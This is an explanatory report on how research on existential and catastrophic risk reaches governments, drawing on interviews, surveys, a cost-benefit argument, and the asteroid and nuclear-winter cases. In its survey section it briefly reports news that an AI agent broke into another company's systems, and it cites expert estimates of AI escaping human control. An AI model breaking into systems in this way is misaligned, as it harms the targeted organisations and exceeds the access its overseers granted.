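# How governments and companies use research on existential and catastrophic risk

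## What catastrophic risk research is and how it reaches decision makers

Catastrophic risk research is the study of events that could kill a large part of humanity or destroy the systems that people everywhere depend on, such as food supply and public health. Its subjects include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Physicists, philosophers, biologists, computer scientists and political scientists contribute to it, and many of them want governments and companies to act on their findings.

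### Definitions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great loss of life or the collapse of vital systems worldwide. Existential risks are the most extreme global catastrophic risks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into academic use in 2002. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, quote his original definition: an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The reference to potential causes most of the difficulty, because by this definition humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it permanently lost the chance to develop further. Judging whether that had happened would require a view of what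 humanity ought to become, and Bostrom's own view, which includes growth into "posthumanity", is not widely shared among civil servants. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, kept the idea of long-term potential in 2020. Sundaram and Mani, who wrote their review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, leave it out and refer to extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

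Researchers disagree about how much harm a global catastrophic risk must threaten. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, proposed the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today. In 2022 the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues raised the threshold to 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to distinguish disasters without historical precedent. Sundaram and Mani call both the 10-million and the 10% figures arbitrary, though researchers use them widely.

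The choice of definition determines which past events count as global catastrophes. The usual count of COVID-19 deaths is about 7 million, but the true number may be 20 million, which would pass the lowest threshold. The 1918 influenza killed at most 100 million people, about 5.4% of those then alive, which is below the 10% threshold. The Black Death is the clearest case above 10%. A health ministry that has prepared for another COVID-19 may therefore have prepared for a global catastrophe under one definition, but for something much smaller under another.

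### The field

Scientists were warning of such disasters long before anyone treated them as a single subject. Physicists alarmed by the atomic bomb, including Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, set an example that later scientists followed. The "concerned scientists" of the nuclear age wrote mainly for politicians and the public, and built institutions to reach them. One was the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which still sets its Doomsday Clock each year to show how close it thinks humanity is to its end.

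Bostrom's 2002 paper proposed an academic field that would study all threats to humanity's survival together. It drew on utilitarian ethics and on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Two university centres followed. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at Cambridge in 2011 or 2012; its researchers have given both dates. More recent work focuses less on philosophy and single disasters and more on how shocks spread through connected systems.

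The field also includes think tanks and campaigning bodies outside the universities, such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), the Future of Life Institute (2014) and, later, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on Latin America. Private foundations have paid for some of the field's growth. For example, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Future of Life Institute supported the first Cambridge conference on the subject, according to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. The field also grew alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they will do the most good.

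The field of catastrophic risk research remains small. Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language work up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". The numbers rose steeply from about 2010. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the literature, those in other European countries for 38.8% (the shares overlap), those in South America for 3.4% and those in Africa for 1.1%. The counts are rough because they include articles about "existential risks" to some industry and miss the reports, shared documents and forum posts in which much of the field's output appears.

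They also miss most of the research on particular hazards. Astronomers who track asteroids and epidemiologists who model pandemics belong to separate research communities, which are older and larger than the field Bostrom named and seldom use its vocabulary. Governments often learn about catastrophic risk from these specialists.

### Why economists would expect neglect

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good because it covers people whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. A country that deflects an asteroid also saves every other country, so each has a reason to wait for another to act. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, made this argument in 2020 and added that future generations stand to gain the most.

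A hypothetical example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and prevents expected losses of $20 billion worldwide. A country that would bear 3% of those losses gains $600 million, which is less than the cost, so it declines to fund the programme if it considers only its own interests. A country that would bear 25% gains $5 billion and might pay for the whole programme alone. Now suppose three-quarters of the benefit goes to people not yet born, who have no votes. The second country's living citizens gain only $1.25 billion, barely more than the cost, although the worldwide benefit is still twenty times the cost. A company has even less incentive to act, because it bears the full cost of its own safeguards and receives very little of the benefit.

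The argument predicts some protection, but too little, with the largest countries supplying most of it. Sundaram and Mani point out that some of these dangers threaten people alive today, and that preparations for the worst case also help in smaller and more frequent disasters. They also list other explanations for neglect: officials have few incentives to look far ahead, and people who have survived so far tend to assume they always will. A government that ignores a warning may be free-riding on other countries, or it may not believe the warning.

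### Channels

Research reaches decision makers by several routes. Some of the examples below come from *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes that draws on CSER's dealings with officials.

- Commissioned assessments: the Finnish government sponsored a report on existential risk in 2017.
- Evidence to inquiries: CSER researchers answered an open call from the House of Lords with a white paper on AI.
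- Intermediary organisations, which turn research into proposals officials can use: Alpenglow, a British group, makes introductions and trains researchers to advise government.
- Secondments and fellowships: the American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists in congressional offices and federal agencies.
- Hiring researchers: Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited specialists from AI companies.
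- Technical standards: a 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization covers the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
- Campaigns: supporters of a Future Generations Bill in the British Parliament lobbied members and drafted a text.
- Insider warnings: in July 1945 Szilard, who had helped to start the atomic bomb project, gathered its scientists' signatures on a petition to restrain the bomb's use.

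The routes differ most in who acts first. When a government asks the question, it is already prepared to consider an answer. Shafer's *Defining Utilization* gives an example from climate policy. The administration of George W. Bush sent thirteen questions to the US National Academies of Sciences, received a reply to each, and then reorganised its climate programmes. A campaigner or an insider has to create interest in the research as well as provide it.

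Many researchers never pass their results to practitioners. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, analysed a 1998 survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists and found that the main barriers to getting research used lay at this first step.

### Levels and kinds of uptake

Uptake is a decision maker's use of research, and it comes in degrees. A minister who mentions extinction in a speech shows some uptake, but much less than one who pays for a stockpile. The five levels of uptake are attention, assessment, commitment, resources and changed practice. They are adapted from seven standards of use that the political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1980. Shafer summarises these, from lowest to highest, as reception (the report arrives), cognition (someone reads it), reference (it changes the reader's perspective), effort (the reader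 uses it to persuade others), adoption (a governing body accepts a recommendation), implementation (an agency builds it into its work) and impact (the original problem changes).

| Level of uptake | What a decision maker does | Nearest standards in Knott and Wildavsky |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Receives the research and takes notice, for instance in a meeting or a speech | Reception, cognition |
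| Assessment | Examines the risk, for instance in a national risk assessment | Reference |
| Commitment | Promises action in a law, policy or published plan | Effort, adoption |
| Resources | Assigns money, staff or equipment | None |
| Changed practice | Does something differently | Implementation |

The five levels match Knott and Wildavsky's standards only loosely. Their early standards concern what happens in a reader's mind, whereas the five levels are based on acts that leave a public trace. Resources have their own level because a government can pass a law and then fail to fund it. Impact has no counterpart because nobody could observe it for most of these risks. If a country stores food for a nuclear winter that never comes, nobody can tell from its experience whether the stores would have worked. Decision makers also do not always go through the levels in order. Landry and colleagues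 treat their version of the ladder as cumulative, with each step resting on the one below, but a ministry can fund a research unit before it has assessed anything.

Scholars also classify uses of research by purpose. Use is instrumental when an official applies a finding to a particular decision, and conceptual when the finding changes how the official understands a problem without settling any decision. It is symbolic when an official cites research to defend a position already held, or announces a study to look active while delaying action. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces the first two labels to Robert Rich and the third to Karin Knorr, both writing in 1977, although writers often associate all three with the American sociologist Carol Weiss. Also in 1977, Weiss contributed the idea of "enlightenment", that research mostly works by gradually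 changing what policy makers think the problem is. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven senses of use.

Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of research are hard to separate. Alkin and King cite the researcher Donald Pelz, who observed in 1978 that evidence has an instrumental use if it persuades an official to choose plan A over plan B. If the official had already chosen B and the evidence strengthens their belief in that choice, the use is conceptual. If the official then shows the evidence to a legislative committee to justify B, the use is symbolic.

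The lower levels reveal little about why research is being used. A government that commissions a study of extinction risk to delay a decision reaches the level of assessment, and so does one that intends to act on the findings. Only later commitments and spending distinguish the two. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) argues that even symbolic use may have some value, because a politician who argues from evidence invites opponents to respond with evidence.

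Decision makers rarely use research of any kind directly. Weiss thought direct use required an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". The National Research Council estimates that programmes backed by evidence of their effectiveness received less than 0.2% of American non-military discretionary spending in 2011. So a government that does nothing with a paper on supervolcanoes may be treating it no worse than most research on schools or prisons.

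### Attribution

Attribution means showing that a policy changed because of a piece of research and would not have changed anyway. The second part is difficult to show. Suppose a university group publishes a report in March urging a health ministry to stockpile masks against an engineered pandemic. In June the ministry announces a stockpile, and the minister quotes the report. But bird flu had broken out abroad in April, a neighbouring country had just bought masks, and the ministry's draft budget from the previous autumn already included them. The report may have doubled the order, given the minister a respectable reason for a purchase the ministry had already planned, or made no difference.

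Participants' own accounts are limited evidence of how research affected a decision. Many people take part in such decisions, and the National Research Council doubts that officials can draw sharp distinctions when they explain how they used what they knew. Researchers have an interest in reporting influence. Britain's periodic assessment of university research, for example, rewards influence on public policy, and CSER's submission for 2021 credited its own research and lobbying with new measures by governments and AI businesses. Landry and colleagues also relied on scholars' reports of their own influence.

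It is also possible to give research too little credit. If research changes how a ministry thinks over ten years, the officials who finally act may never have heard of the researchers, and a search for citations will find nothing. Documents with dates on them are usually the best evidence. In the invented case, the autumn budget line is weak evidence that the university group had influence. A February draft plan with no masks in it, followed by a June plan that copied the report's quantities, would be strong evidence.

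## What officials and policy advisers say about catastrophic risk

Officials may neglect a catastrophic risk because they don't believe in it, or because something stops them from acting on it. Asking them is one way to find out which, but few researchers have done so. Even on AI, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) names only one earlier study of American policy makers' opinions, a survey of 690 local officials about uses such as driverless cars and automated surgery.

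### Sixteen interviews

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) gives the most detailed account. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people from late 2019 through 2020, for 30 to 80 minutes each. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for civil society groups or businesses. All had jobs connected with AI or biotechnology policy, but not all dealt with catastrophic threats. The interviewer had a list of open questions and could follow up on the answers. The questions covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well present arrangements would cope, and what stood in the way of better ones. Nathan and Hyams sorted the transcripts into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

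Sceptical interviewees mostly doubted that governments were ready, and seldom doubted the risks themselves. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An interviewee who writes AI policy did not know how governments would respond to an international crisis involving AI. Several interviewees expected reform only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had rethought homeland security only after the attacks of September 11, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. Other interviewees turned quickly from the threats to what could be done about them. When asked about dangers from future technology, a British research official talked about what the government could learn from its response to COVID-19. Nathan and Hyams call this a "problem-solving mindset".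 It suits hazards with an obvious next step, but officials may stop discussing hazards that lack one.

Under realism, interviewees described the political limits on their work. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as unpredictable. A person with long UN experience said that international civil servants respond to member states' mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and agencies competing for the same budgets. However, one former government researcher put more weight on lawmakers' "bandwidth", comparing them to "single parents with three jobs". Short-termism and limited attention call for different remedies, because a lawmaker who has no time to think about supervolcanoes might welcome a good two-page briefing, but it will not sway one who expects to lose votes by spending on them.

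The interviewees were more hopeful about their own influence. One, who works to influence legislators, described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress that an aspect of catastrophic risk deserved more attention. The two changed a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee said the member "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". This account comes only from the interviewee, but if it is accurate, research influenced funding without ever getting the member's attention.

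Many interviewees placed their hopes outside government, in professional standards, codes of conduct, investors and the culture of research. The head of one non-governmental organisation wanted to reward scientists for working on safety policy, because that work currently brings them neither profit nor tenure. Another warned that rules in one country might drive businesses to a country without them. Scientists may be reluctant to govern themselves, because they often expect policy makers to do it. For a companion study, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists in AI and biotechnology, many of whom preferred to leave policy to others. One senior AI researcher found the subject "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said that colleagues knew someone would have to build institutions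 to control their inventions, but saw it as someone else's job.

Nathan and Hyams summarise the obstacles and opportunities at three levels:

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | No new ones | Individual action; support for non-governmental organisations |
| Institutional | Short-term incentives; policy language; reform momentum; neglect of the topic | Policy language; reform momentum; possibly institutional reform |
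| Societal | Economic competition; strategic competition | None |

Language and momentum appear as both opportunities and obstacles because an established term or programme can either help a new issue advance or crowd it out. The table lists institutional reform only as a possibility because interviewees did not mention ideas such as a commission for future generations. The lack of opportunities at the societal level is partly a matter of definition, since Nathan and Hyams reason that any change must begin with a person or an institution. The lack of obstacles at the individual level may be misleading, because people explaining why their field falls short are unlikely to name their own judgement as a cause.

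Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through snowball sampling. They began with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then followed up suggestions of further names. This brought in some very senior people, but people tend to suggest others they know, so an opinion may be common among the interviewees because they move in the same circles. Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their findings hold for policy makers in general, and they do not count how many interviewees held each view. Even if the sample had been random, and half of the 16 had held some opinion, the share in the wider group could have been anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The interviews are good evidence that an obstacle exists and of how it works, but not of how common it is.

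This also weakens one of the study's larger conclusions. People in both AI and biotechnology doubted present arrangements, which Nathan and Hyams take as a reason to treat catastrophic risk from new technology as one problem with common solutions. But interviewees from overlapping networks might have shared these doubts even if the two fields needed quite different remedies.

### Whether to speak of catastrophe

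Interviewees disagreed about whether "global catastrophic risk" was a useful term. One said that such talk "scares" senior leaders and would seem "too far out" to officials who work on risk, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to the language officials already use. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within three to five years a person could tell a four-star general that they worked on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams think both may have a point. Familiar language may help insiders get a forgotten item onto an agenda, while the starker term may help build the public support governments would need to confront obstacles such as military competition.

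A researcher who had interviewed Spanish risk-management officials with a colleague, Juan García, found them similarly uneasy. The researcher described the experience in a reply to *What would you ask a policymaker about existential risks*, an online request for advice from someone planning interviews with senior policy makers in Ireland. The researcher warned that officials would "talk in circles" if an interviewer began with global catastrophic risks, and would rather discuss forest fires and floods. They were more willing to voice worries about extreme food shortages as a personal opinion than when the remark might reflect on their organisation. A ministry's public documents may therefore understate what its staff privately fear. The Irish interviews became a master's dissertation, *Exploring Irish Policymakers Understanding of Existential Risks*. Its author later admitted to "a long list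 of things I did wrong", which suggests such interviews are difficult.

Nine specialists in catastrophic risk policy also favoured familiar language when a researcher interviewed them about food supply after a global catastrophe. They thought preparations would win support more easily if presented as a response to climate change or as a way to help economic growth or national security. They also thought research improves a proposal but does little to make a government adopt it, and that long-term relationships with officials and being ready for political opportunities matter more. All nine had some interest in effective altruism, so their answers are better evidence of what advisers think than of what officials think. Seven experts also answered a survey. Six of them thought ten full-time advocates would have at least a 10% chance of achieving a policy breakthrough in their country, and three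 put the chance above 50%, though people who have chosen this work may overrate what it can do.

Advocates who frame a catastrophic risk in terms of a familiar one can also win a commitment that doesn't cover the catastrophe they care about. A ministry that agrees to store grain against droughts will probably buy only enough for a drought, and that reserve would run out early in a nuclear winter.

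### Barriers inside government

In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues analyse the literature using a database search that returned 3,437 documents. They also list several reasons, from a researcher's perspective, why many countries leave this research out of their risk assessments. Problems that affect everyday life seem more pressing. Most government agencies deal with particular hazards, and few are responsible for catastrophic risk as a category. Researchers lack a standard framework for comparing risks, and the risk matrices that governments use can hide how much worse a global catastrophe would be than an ordinary disaster. Because so many of the researchers are in the United States and Britain, officials elsewhere may have no local experts to consult.

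Jehn and colleagues measured where researchers work, but they did not question officials, so their other explanations rest on their own judgement and earlier writing. The point about agencies, though, fits what Nathan and Hyams heard about topics that no agency is responsible for. For example, a health ministry has staff who would read a paper on engineered pandemics, but it is nobody's job to read one on how a pandemic, a long power failure and a food shortage might combine.

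Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, published a short paper called *Global existential risks* in 2023, with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the government's views. The centre thought that nuclear war and climate change were becoming more dangerous, but that scepticism about the idea of existential risk was also growing. It mentioned critics who consider most of the familiar risks, apart from large-scale nuclear war, too improbable or too distant to justify much spending, as well as controversies around some of the field's leading figures and donors. It also noted that some people now prefer to speak of a "polycrisis", in which several strained systems fail together.

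The paper ends by asking how governments should divide limited attention and money among threats with different likelihoods and timescales. It proposes no answer or programme, so it is evidence that officials are paying attention to these threats, but of little else. It also shows that officials may judge the research partly by the people and philosophy they associate with it. Policy Horizons Canada traces much of the alarm about existential risk to longtermism, the view that future people matter as much as people alive now and that the distant future is very important because so many people could live in it. An official who rejects longtermism might also reject the warnings about existential risk.

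### Recent surveys

American security specialists, at least, seem to think AI is dangerous. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Among those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would personally accept. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Asked what was missing from defences against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Overall, respondents supported safeguards but had little confidence that institutions could deliver them.

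The 61% figure does not mean that most respondents think a catastrophe is likely, because it includes, for example, a respondent who would accept a 1% risk and estimates the risk at 1%. The sample also leans towards people already interested in AI, since more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. The timing may also have affected the answers. As Tkeshelashvili explains in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the survey opened on 30 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, and closed on 15 July. Just after it closed, news emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems.

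There is less evidence about legislators. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 American states, but its purpose was to learn how AI regulation becomes a partisan issue. ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* describes how campaigners have collected lawmakers' signatures, but those who sign are not a representative sample of a parliament.

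People who accept that there is a danger may still doubt the proposed remedies. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports how 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measures in early 2025. The study used the Delphi method, so the specialists answered in several rounds and could revise their views after learning what the group thought. They had limited confidence that most of the measures were either feasible or desirable, and their doubts grew from round to round. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term and that progress might depend on individual states and voluntary measures. This is close to what Nathan and Hyams' interviewees had said about governance outside government.

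Voter indifference, another possible reason for politicians to hold back, looks like a weak explanation in New Zealand. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 adults, weighted to match the population. It found that 66% wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and 60% wanted a dedicated commission or agency. Only 8% to 15% were opposed, while about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support differed little between left and right, and trust in scientists was the best predictor of it. Kerr and colleagues, who want a national strategy for these risks, contrast this support with the country's limited preparations. But respondents could approve of a plan without giving anything up, and politicians also need to know whether people would sacrifice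 something else to pay for it and whether anyone would change their vote.

### The cost-benefit argument

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments do not need to accept longtermism to spend far more on catastrophic risk. A well-known longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent so many future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using this argument in politics. Many citizens reject its premise, and a government that accepted it would soon lose its voters because it would have to demand enormous sacrifices from people alive today, such as cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in risk.

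They instead apply the method that American agencies use for safety regulations. Economists estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, for example from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is about the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses for the "value of a statistical life". Its main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

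Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the usual 10% of humanity. They start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk over the century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

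Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population below 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in it would be at least 5/9. For 330 million Americans, the package would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, and the calculation excludes benefits to people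 in other countries. With the assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The weakest step is the assumption that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of possible worlds that fit present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points, roughly one-thirtieth of the risk they estimate. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe. The result therefore depends heavily on Ord's estimates, and the largest of them, for AI, is also the most speculative. Officials who distrust longtermists may also doubt these estimates because Ord is a longtermist.

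The case for pandemic measures doesn't depend on such estimates. One study put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Reducing the annual probability of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost.

This argument would help with some of the difficulties officials describe. It answers people who object to the philosophy behind the field, and it would also help a health official who is asking for money. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees said that a finance ministry responds to a request for preparedness funding by asking "what's the return on that investment?" A cost-benefit analysis gives a figure in terms the ministry already uses.

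A favourable cost-benefit ratio does much less to overcome short-termism. The costs fall in this year's budget, but no politician will get credit for a disaster that does not happen. American presidents have required cost-benefit analysis of major regulations since the 1980s, but most of this package would need money from Congress, which does not have to do such analysis. The package also covers vaccines, nuclear diplomacy and computer science, so no single agency would ask for all of it. A favourable ratio also does not remove the fear that a country that slows down its own AI companies will fall behind its rivals.

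Shulman and Thornley concede several of these points, accepting that people find global catastrophes hard to imagine, that individual campaigners bear the burden of work that benefits everyone, and that politicians have little incentive to take up the cause. They expect committed advocates to overcome this by making the danger more prominent. The New Zealand survey suggests that the public may be more receptive than they assume, but their own account of recent American policy is less encouraging. The Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, less than a tenth of what their COVID-19 calculation would justify in a single year. Congress dropped the money when the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, even though COVID-19 had presumably made nearly all its members aware of the danger.

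## Asteroid impacts and nuclear winter: two scientific warnings and what governments did

In June 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists published evidence in *Science* that an asteroid impact had ended the age of the dinosaurs. They had found unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites, in a thin layer of clay. The clay was laid down about 66 million years ago, when about 75% of known species died out. The scientists estimated that the asteroid was about 10 kilometres wide, and argued that dust from the impact had blocked sunlight and stopped plants from growing.

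Astronomers wanted to know how many such objects could still hit the Earth, and governments eventually paid them to look. Atmospheric scientists wondered whether a nuclear war could darken the sky in the same way. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), a report to Congress by Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, describes how this research on nuclear war began. The asteroid hypothesis led to discussions at the US National Academy of Sciences in 1981, and in April 1982 a panel met there to consider the dust that nuclear explosions would raise. The panel also discussed smoke, which scientists had only just recognised as a problem.

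### The search for asteroids

NASA held a workshop on asteroid impacts in 1981 but never formally published its report. Congress became interested after an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon in 1989, and it asked NASA to study how to find more asteroids. A group led by the astronomer David Morrison wrote the resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in 1992. *The Spaceguard Survey* concentrated on asteroids more than 1 kilometre wide because the group thought an impact by one could ruin harvests worldwide. It proposed a network of six telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but NASA did not build the network.

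In July 1994 more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks as large as the Earth. That same week, the science committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find, within ten years, 90% of the large objects that come near the Earth. NASA adopted this goal in 1998. The committee could make such a specific request quickly because Morrison's group had already worked out what a search would involve. A harmless collision on another planet was enough to prompt action in this case, although some of the officials whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed expected reform only after a disaster.

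It was easy to check whether the goal had been met. If a new survey detects 100 large asteroids and 90 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 90% complete. In 2011 NASA announced that astronomers had found 93% of an estimated 981 near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre wide. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so finding them removed most of the estimated risk of a global catastrophe from asteroids.

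Congress extended the search in 2005 with the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which gave NASA until the end of 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide. An object that size could devastate a region. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme, and it missed the deadline. By early 2025 astronomers had found about 11,000 of an estimated 25,000 such objects, or roughly 45%.

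NASA was slow to fund the search. It spent about $4 million on it in 2009 and $40 million in 2014. In 2016, after its inspector general had criticised the programme's loose management, NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office to run the work. It requested about $250 million for planetary defence in 2024, largely for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to complete the 140-metre search. But planetary defence still competes with NASA's other missions for money, and in 2022 NASA proposed delaying the telescope by two years to fund them. The launch deadline is now June 2028.

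### DART and asteroid 2024 YR4

NASA also tested whether a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path. On 26 September 2022, its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a 580-kilogram spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, at about 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect from Earth by timing its orbit. The impact shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Rock thrown off by the collision also pushed the asteroid, so the total push was between 2.2 and 4.9 times what the spacecraft alone would have delivered. The mission cost about $325 million.

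The test changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. If a spacecraft gave the same push to a similar asteroid orbiting the Sun, the asteroid's position would shift by roughly 2,600 kilometres over ten years (3 × 0.0027 metres per second × 315 million seconds, where the factor of 3 appears because a change in speed also changes how long each orbit takes). This is less than half the Earth's radius, so a single spacecraft might not turn a direct hit into a miss. This method therefore depends on the survey finding the asteroid decades ahead, or on sending several spacecraft.

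A real alert came soon afterwards. In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose to 3.1%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). An asteroid of that size could destroy a city but would not cause a global catastrophe, and it is too small to count towards the 2005 target. In response, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued its first threat notice, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). The network had already agreed to issue a notice whenever an object more than 10 metres wide had at least a 1% chance of impact, so the notice did not depend on persuading a minister that this asteroid deserved attention.

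The probability rose even though the asteroid was not moving closer to a collision course. New observations narrowed the range of possible paths, and the Earth took up a larger share of that range until further observations excluded it. In February 2025 astronomers ruled out an Earth impact but were left with a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon. In February 2026 they used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule that out too, and ESA expects the asteroid to pass more than 20,000 kilometres from the Moon.

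### The nuclear winter hypothesis

In 1981 the Swedish journal *Ambio* commissioned the chemist Paul Crutzen to write about how nuclear war would affect the ozone layer, but he and a colleague, John Birks, also considered smoke from fires. They speculated that a war might burn a million square kilometres of forest. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then estimated how the smoke would affect temperatures. Some of them had already modelled the dust cloud from the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Their paper appeared in *Science* in December 1983, and people usually call it TTAPS, after their initials.

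TTAPS describes how nuclear explosions would start fires in cities and forests, producing black soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but very intense fires might carry some of it into the stratosphere, where there is no rain. Sunlight would heat the soot there and lift it higher, and later models suggest it could stay for years. Less sunlight would reach the ground, so the surface would cool and crops would fail, even in countries outside the war. For many of the wars it modeled involving several thousand megatons of explosive power, the TTAPS group estimated that land temperatures would fall to between −15°C and −25°C. They thought even 100 megatons could have a large effect if the bombs fell on cities.

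Toon still emphasises the link with the dinosaurs. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces an October 2026 lecture, says explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, while environmental change and social breakdown could kill about ten times as many by destroying agriculture.

Sagan, whose television series *Cosmos* had made him famous, presented the findings to the public before the paper came out. On 31 October 1983, ABC News reported the conclusions of Sagan and more than 100 other scientists, in a broadcast shown by the documentary maker Retro Report. The publicity drew wide attention but also gave opponents a reason to treat the science as campaigning. A critic in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* thought the publicity arrangements looked more like stock-market manipulation or disguised politics than honest inquiry.

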